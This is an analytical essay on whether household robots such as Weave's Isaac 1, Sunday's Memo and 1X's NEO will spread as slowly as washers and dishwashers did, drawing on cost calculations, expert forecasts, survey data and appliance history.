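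1X's NEO is more ambitious and, so far, more dependent on people. According to The Robot Report, 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights. For chores NEO doesn't know, the owner books a session with a 1X operator, who guides the robot through the job and gives it an example to learn from. DeGeurin writes that a person in a virtual-reality headset controls NEO as it does its chores, and links to a Wall Street Journal reporter's trial of the robot. That trial was in 2025, but the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра still described NEO the same way in October 2026.

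The Nori A3 costs about a fifth as much as Isaac 1, but the owner has to teach it its tasks. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, warns that it may not suit every buyer for this reason. It is good value for people who enjoy teaching a robot, but probably not for those who just want the laundry done.

A household can also hire a robot. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that sells cleaning by humanoid robots as a service. The family doesn't have to spend $8,000 on a robot or find space for it, much as coin laundries let people wash clothes without owning a washer.

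It is harder to establish whether the promised robots arrived. Sunday's reached homes, though fewer than planned. Weave promised Isaac 1 for autumn, and in early December DeGeurin described it, along with a humanoid from LG, as on sale to early adopters, but it is unclear how many buyers had an Isaac 1 by then. 1X said it would ship its first NEOs to homes in 2026, and heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* describes a California factory already in production, with the first private deliveries due by the end of the year. That promise was still open with less than a month left in the year.

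Independent tests are scarce. In one, the technology journalist Joanna Stern kept a folding robot from the start-up 7X Robotics in her basement for a summer, and it took over the Sunday-night folding. Stern says she "Kind of" lived the dream of having AI do the laundry. Her account is limited evidence because it covers one robot in one household.

A robot that needs a remote operator is still an attended machine. It resembles the commercial laundry of the 1920s more than the automatic washer, since the family pays an outsider to do part of the work. People once objected to strangers handling their dirty clothes, and remote operators raise a similar concern because they see inside the house. IT之家 reports that some consumers see remote control of Isaac 1 as a privacy risk. 1X offers zones that NEO will not enter and can blur people's faces.

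### Dishes

Sunday says Memo can clear plates and glasses, throw out food scraps, and load and start the dishwasher. The company shows Memo cleaning up in an uncut video. These abilities would cover three of the five steps a dishwasher leaves to people, with only unloading the dishes and putting them away remaining.

Sunday has not published a test of this like its July test of folding, and it says it is still working on making Memo's skills reliable in other people's kitchens. Plates are easier to handle than shirts in that they keep their shape, but dishes need a much more reliable robot, because a dropped wine glass can break while a dropped shirt can just be picked up. Even with a 99.1 percent success rate, a household that ran a full load of 80 pieces every day would lose about five pieces a week if every failure broke one.

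### Floors and the robot vacuum

The robot vacuum is the only home robot with a long sales record. Electrolux put one on sale in 2001, and iRobot launched the Roomba at about $200 in September 2002. Two decades later, rough industry estimates put robot vacuums in between a tenth and a sixth of American homes, far below the dishwasher's 75 percent.

A robot vacuum can't climb stairs or clean a sofa, so most owners still need an ordinary vacuum cleaner. Someone pushing a vacuum can pick up a sock on the way past, but a robot's owner has to clear socks and cables off the floor beforehand or untangle them from the brush later. Early models had a small bin that needed emptying every run or two, and they crossed the room in a semi-random pattern that missed patches.

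Manufacturers have worked on these remaining steps one at a time. Robots that map the house and clean in rows arrived around 2010. In 2018 iRobot introduced a dock that empties the robot's bin, and by the early 2020s docks could also wash mop pads. Cameras now help robots steer around cables and pet mess. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a model with a small arm that picks up socks, but stairs are still the main difficulty.

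iRobot did not survive this race as an independent company. Its revenue fell from about $1.56 billion in 2021 to $682 million in 2024, as Chinese rivals such as Roborock and Ecovacs brought out better navigation and combined vacuuming with mopping sooner. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022 and gave up in January 2024 after European regulators objected. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy, with a plan to hand ownership to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots and held much of its debt.

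Worldwide shipments of robot vacuums still grew by more than a tenth in 2024, to about 20 million. Something similar happened to Bendix, which was out of the washer business by about 1956 even though the automatic washers it had pioneered were outselling wringer washers.

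## What does the appliance record suggest about how fast home robots will be taken up?

The appliance record suggests that a home robot can sell even if it does only part of a chore, but that few households will pay late-2026 prices for one that only folds clothes. The record is much less useful for predicting when robots will spread, because housework machines took from seven to 35 years to go from a tenth of American homes to half, and a robot differs from all of them.

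The argument that robots will spread as slowly as washers and dishwashers did runs like this:

1. Households buy machines that do only part of a chore.
2. They buy one when the time it saves is worth more than it costs, and when no paid service does the job better for the money.
3. Machines that save housework have usually taken decades to spread.
4. Home robots are like those machines in the ways that determined their speed.

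Conclusion: home robots will take decades to reach half of homes.

The evidence is best for the claim that people buy partial automation. The likeness between robots and appliances is the weakest part.

### Robots that do part of a chore

Most American households bought washers and dryers even though they still had to fold the clothes themselves, so a robot probably doesn't have to do all the laundry before people want it. When Sunday posted the results of its trial, some commenters, according to 周, asked whether its robot, Memo, could iron, make beds or put clothes away, while many others just asked for one.

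A folding robot, however, has to work unattended. People put up with standing over a wringer washer because it saved them hours of scrubbing. But Memo takes several times as long as a person to fold a load, so anyone who had to stay beside it would lose time.

People who own a robot may not use it much. Memo folded 93 garments per home over several weeks, about as many as an average household washes in one week. Some families may have received their robot late in the trial, and Sunday doesn't test Memo on socks or underwear. But people who volunteered for a robot still seem to have kept folding much of their own laundry.

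Higher standards could also use up some of the time saved. Two average adults together spend about 33 minutes on each load. If a robot took over 15 minutes of folding, they would have to wash about 80 percent more clothes to spend as much time on laundry as before, which seems unlikely when most people already change clothes every day. But some of the robot's folding will probably save no time, because people now leave some sheets and T-shirts unfolded in the basket.

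### What a robot costs each week

Weave sells its Isaac 1 robot for $7,999 or $449 a month. Buyers can add a premium membership for $99 a month, according to The Gadgeteer, a product review site. 1X charges $20,000 or $499 a month for NEO, according to PYMNTS. The table spreads the purchase prices over five years without interest, then divides the weekly cost by the value of an hour. The result is the number of hours a robot must save each week to cover its cost.

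| Robot and payment | Cost per week | Hours to save at $7.25 an hour | At $15 | At $30 | At $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac 1, bought | $31 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Isaac 1, bought, with membership | $54 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Isaac 1, subscription | $104 | 14.3 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| NEO, bought | $77 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| NEO, subscription | $115 | 15.9 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

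Two average adults together spend 2.4 hours a week on laundry. If they value their time at $30 an hour, all of that time is worth less than the Isaac 1 subscription costs, and the robot doesn't do every step of the laundry.

The result changes a great deal if the robot does several chores. The next table shows how much an hour of saved time must be worth for Isaac 1 to break even. It assumes that tidying and making beds take 15 minutes a day, and that loading and unloading the dishwasher once a day takes six minutes. Weave doesn't claim that Isaac 1 can do dishes, so the last row describes a more capable robot at the same price.

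| What the robot takes over | Hours saved per week | Break-even value of an hour, bought | Break-even value of an hour, subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | 0.7 to 1.4 | $22 to $43 | $73 to $145 |
| All laundry steps | 2.4 | $13 | $43 |
| Folding, tidying and making beds | 2.5 to 3.2 | $10 to $12 | $33 to $42 |
| The same, plus loading and unloading the dishwasher | 3.2 to 3.9 | $8 to $10 | $27 to $33 |

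A robot that folded, tidied and made beds would be worth $7,999 to many families, provided it lasted five years and needed no help from them. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist who heads Spelman College, similarly told Business Insider, as 凤凰网科技 reported, that people will seriously consider paying a high price only if one robot does enough useful jobs.

Each extra chore makes the robot harder to build. A folding robot can stay in one place because people bring the clothes to it, while a tidying robot has to move through rooms with children, pets and furniture. A robot that only folds would therefore be easier to make reliable but harder to justify buying.

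The five-year life is also a guess. eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* reports a two-year warranty on Weave's earlier robot, Isaac 0, which stays in one place and only folds. If Isaac 1 lasted two years, it would cost $77 a week.

After 18 months, buying a robot is cheaper than subscribing to one. A subscription still suits a family that isn't sure it wants a robot, because it can stop paying and lose nothing more, unlike a family that fell behind on washer payments in the 1920s.

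Households also have more reason to wait than washer buyers did. In 1939, waiting a year saved about $4 on a $70 washer. If robot prices fall 12.8 percent a year, as microwave prices once did, waiting a year would save about $1,000 on an Isaac 1, plus $480 in interest at 6 percent. Together these savings come to $29 a week, nearly as much as the robot's whole weekly cost. A steep fall is plausible, since Sunday expects mass production to at least halve the cost of a Memo.

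For a household that values its time at $15 an hour, a robot that only folds would have to cost less than about $2,800 to $5,500 over five years to be worth buying. Weave's Isaac 0 may be getting close to that range. 爱范儿's *54000 元，买一个会叠衣服的机器人，值吗？* (2026), a Chinese technology article, puts it at $3,999 plus $49 a month, or about $6,900 over five years. But eWeek lists the same machine at $7,999, so either Weave halved the price or one of the reports is wrong.

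Well-off households will probably buy first, as they did with dishwashers. Hertog and Hollis (2022), in *If robots steal our jobs, will they also take out our trash?*, point out that poorer people already spend more time on housework than richer people, a gap that expensive robots could widen.

### Hiring a robot, or a laundry

In August 2026 Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began hiring out robots at $30 an hour to vacuum, wipe counters and take out the trash, in a pilot open to 1,000 homes (Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?*). An Isaac 1 subscription costs as much per week as three and a half hours of this service. Tau's customers don't have to store the robot or pay for repairs.

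But customers pay for every hour the robot works, which may be more than the hours it saves them. If Tau's robots work at half a person's pace, as Memo does, the customer pays $60 for each hour of work saved, and a person who cleaned for $40 an hour would be cheaper.

Home robots also compete with laundry services. At 4.3 loads a week, the Isaac 1 subscription costs $24 a load for folding alone, so any laundry that washed, dried and folded a load for less would be a better deal. Laundries may also get cheaper, because they can spread the price of a machine like the French towel-folding robot over thousands of towels.

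Households that can afford a $7,999 robot can usually afford to pay someone else to do the work, as better-off families could in the 1920s. This would slow adoption most among the households otherwise most likely to buy early.

### Cameras and remote operators

Isaac 1 and NEO still rely on remote operators for some jobs. When Isaac 1 gets stuck on a garment, a Weave specialist takes over for five to ten seconds and then hands control back, according to 爱范儿. eWeek, citing The Register, reports that these specialists can see through cameras on the robot's head and wrists. Mielnik (2026) says in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that remote control of NEO raises doubts about users' privacy.

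The appliance record suggests that such doubts put off some buyers but not most. In the 1920s, millions of families sent their dirty clothes to strangers despite similar doubts. Before that, many American families had a live-in servant, who saw more than a remote operator does.

However, a camera can store its images. Hertog and Hollis point out that a cleaning robot's data could reveal how many people live in a home and what their routines are, and that its internet connection could reveal its location. They ask who should own such data and decide how companies use it.

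It probably matters whether the owner or the robot starts a remote session. A 1X owner books an operator and can hide the mail first. Weave's Isaac 1 calls for help by itself, so its owner can't know when someone will be looking, although its cameras switch off and fold away when it is idle. In an earlier description of Weave's robot on the site of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the owner requested remote help.

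Sacra, an investment research firm, says Weave's product is closer to a managed service than an appliance, because the company's costs rise each time a remote operator steps in. If a family has 100 garments a week and an operator paid $20 an hour corrects one garment in ten, for ten seconds each, the help costs 56 cents a week. If the operator has to fold 15 pairs of trousers from start to finish, at two minutes each, it costs $10. Brief corrections are cheap enough to continue for years, so remote operators may stay long after robots can fold most things by themselves.

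### Why robots might spread faster or slower than washers

Home robots have an advantage over the older machines because companies can teach them new chores after a family buys them. This weakens one reason to wait, since an early buyer can run next year's software on this year's robot, unless the software needs new hardware.

Like refrigerators and microwaves, home robots have an advantage over automatic washers and dishwashers because they need no new pipes. Space is also a smaller problem than it was for wringer washers with their rinse tubs. The home robot Isaac 1 takes up about 18 by 19 inches of floor, according to 爱范儿.

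Robots can also work with machines that people already have. Companies don't need to build a robot that scrubs shirts, because 85 percent of American homes have a washer. In ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), the makers of a new robot say it can load washers and fold towels. A robot that reliably loaded dishwashers might bring some of the 19 million unused ones back into use.

Other differences suggest slower uptake. A washer does its work inside a closed tub, while a robot moves among people and fragile things. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that NEO's new hands can sense touch and control their grip, but argues that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. New Market Pitch's blog post *Humanoid robots at home* adds that it is still unclear who would be responsible for accidents and damage. That uncertainty could put off families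 with small children in particular.

Robots can also create work for the people around them. Hertog and Hollis cite a study of Japanese elder care homes in which robots gave the human caregivers more tasks and raised overall costs. Private homes are different from care homes, but owners of robot vacuums already have to clear socks off the floor before running them.

A robot also depends on its maker for updates and remote operators, which a washer never needed. If Weave or 1X went bankrupt, as the makers of Laundroid and the Roomba did, its robots could lose both, and perhaps much of their usefulness. Someone who had paid $20,000 for one could lose a lot, while a subscriber would lose little.

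These differences make the microwave a better model than the dishwasher if robots get cheap and reliable, and a worse one if they stay expensive or need constant help. Neither is much help in predicting the early years. The dryer went on sale in 1938 and took about 19 years, including World War II, to reach a tenth of American homes, and the robot vacuum took about 20. At that pace, robots that first went on sale in 2026 would reach a tenth of homes in the mid-2040s, and half between the early 2050s and about 2080.

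Growth could be much quicker than that. If 10,000 American homes had a robot at the end of 2027 and the number doubled every year, it would pass 13 million, about a tenth of American homes, in 2038. If it doubled every two years, it would take until 2048. Factories could probably keep up, since they already make about 20 million robot vacuums a year, though these are far simpler machines. Demand and reliability are more likely to limit growth.

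### What experts forecast in 2021, and what has happened since

In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 experts how much housework and care work machines could take over. According to Jesus College, Oxford, 29 were from Britain and 36 from Japan. The panel included academics, corporate researchers and business people, with similar numbers of men and women.

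For each of 17 tasks, the experts estimated what percentage of the time people now spend on it could be automated within five and ten years. Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which the experts answered separately, saw a summary of everyone's answers with anonymous explanations, and could then revise their own. Fifty-seven of the 65 did so, which brought the estimates somewhat closer together.

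On average, the experts thought that people could automate 27 percent of the time spent on a task within five years and 39 percent within ten. The average counts every task equally, regardless of how much time people spend on it, so it doesn't mean 39 percent of all housework. The experts expected more automation of housework (44 percent in ten years) than of care work (28 percent). They put grocery shopping highest, at 59 percent, and physical childcare lowest, at 21 percent. Individual experts' ten-year averages ranged from 9 to 72 percent.

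British men were the most optimistic:

| Average forecast (% of time) | Britain, 5 years | Britain, 10 years | Japan, 5 years | Japan, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28 | 38 | 26 | 38 |
| Men | 34 | 46 | 22 | 35 |

In the ten-year forecasts, British men were eight points above the next-highest group, while Japanese men were only two points below Japanese women. Lehdonvirta and colleagues stress the Japanese men's pessimism, and many of these men may do so little housework that they see little demand for automating it. But British men also do less housework than British women, so lack of experience can't by itself explain why Japanese men expected less automation. The panel was small and not a random sample, so the gaps may not hold for experts in general.

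The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so their five-year forecasts fell due between September 2025 and June 2026.

| Chore | 5-year forecast (%) | 10-year forecast (%) | State of the technology in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household cleaning | 34 | 46 | Robot vacuums and mops on sale for years; humanoid cleaners in a pilot |
| Dish washing | 33 | 47 | Robots load dishwashers in company videos |
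| Ironing and folding | 31 | 44 | Memo folded 99 percent of test garments; its trial didn't cover ironing |
| Laundry | 29 | 43 | One company says its robot can load washers |

The folding forecast looks about right, or even cautious. If folding takes up more than a third of the time people spend on ironing and folding, Memo's test results in July 2026 already beat the forecast 31 percent, at least for the garments it was tested on. Yet hardly any homes had a folding robot. The NESS's *The Future of (Unpaid) Work* (2023), a post on a skeptics' blog, pointed out that the study forecast what people could automate, not what they would. The forecasts for dishes and floors are harder to check, because the experts may have counted better dishwashers and vacuums as well as robots.

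Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked the experts to leave cost and social acceptance out of their answers, but many found this hard. One wrote that most manual tasks could be automated in a suitable environment and that the real obstacle was cost.

Companies' forecasts about their own products have been less reliable. In its Y Combinator profile, Weave promised a robot that would tidy and fold by the fall of 2025. Instead, it launched the stationary Isaac 0 in February 2026 and promised the mobile Isaac 1 for that fall. Sunday's trial covered fewer homes than planned. Jason Corso, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Business Insider that a general-purpose home robot that adapts to its users is still many years away. Corso has no sales target to protect, but this is one person's judgment about a more capable machine than the ones now on sale.

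### What people say they would pay

*Humanoide Haushaltsroboter wären vielen mehrere Tausend Euro wert*, a September 2026 press release from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reported that 42 percent of Germans expected humanoid household robots to become part of everyday life and that 28 percent would pay at least €5,000 for one. Only 5 percent would pay €10,000 or more, according to Matta's *5.000 Euro für einen Roboter, den es noch gar nicht gibt*. Isaac 1's price is between €5,000 and €10,000 and NEO's is well above €10,000, so at most about one German in 20 says they would pay for a NEO.

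Far fewer would probably do so. About one in eight of the people who signed up for news of FoldiMate later paid to reserve one. If the same share of the 28 percent followed through, fewer than 4 percent of Germans would buy a robot at €5,000. That adjustment is crude, since signing up for news is different from answering a survey. But the main objection, made in Matta's title, is that people were pricing a robot that doesn't exist yet.

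General interest is an even weaker guide to how fast people will buy home robots. Bitkom's *Haushaltsroboter erobern das Eigenheim* (2017) found that 42 percent of Germans could imagine using a household robot in future, and that 15 percent already had one, such as a robot vacuum. In August 2026, nearly half could imagine having a humanoid at home (dpa-AFX's *Fast jeder Zweite will Roboter im Haushalt helfen lassen* (2026)). The questions differ, but many Germans have been open to robots for at least nine years, so openness alone evidently doesn't make them buy.

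Uptake of home robots may depend as much on who makes the buying decision as on how many people are interested. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a Japanese study that found dishwasher ownership was associated with women's incomes but not men's. The study found no such difference for air conditioners, computers or mobile phones. If home robots follow the same pattern as dishwashers, surveys of interest in them should ask the person who folds the laundry.

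### What to watch for

Some of these questions will have answers within a few years, if companies and statistical agencies publish the right figures.

- **Sales of Weave's two robots.** Isaac 0 only folds and Isaac 1 also tidies. If the folding machine sells better at a lower price, buyers are happy with part of a chore. If people pay extra for Isaac 1, doing several chores matters more. By July 2026 Weave had not said how many Isaac 0s it had sold.
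- **Use after a year.** A robot that its owner still ran every week a year after buying it would have passed a test that one dishwasher in five fails. Cancelled subscriptions would be a warning.
- **Loads of laundry.** The federal energy survey already asks how many loads households wash. If homes with robots wash much more than similar homes without them, higher standards are using up some of the saving. A raffle like the one in Bogotá would give a better answer.
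- **Prices below about $4,000.** If middle-income families still don't buy a reliable folding robot at that price, people mind folding less than the calculations above assume. If they buy it quickly, price was the main obstacle.
- **Robots without remote operators.** A company could sell the same robot with and without remote help. If many buyers chose the one without, even though it folded fewer things, privacy would be a bigger barrier than it was for the laundries of the 1920s.
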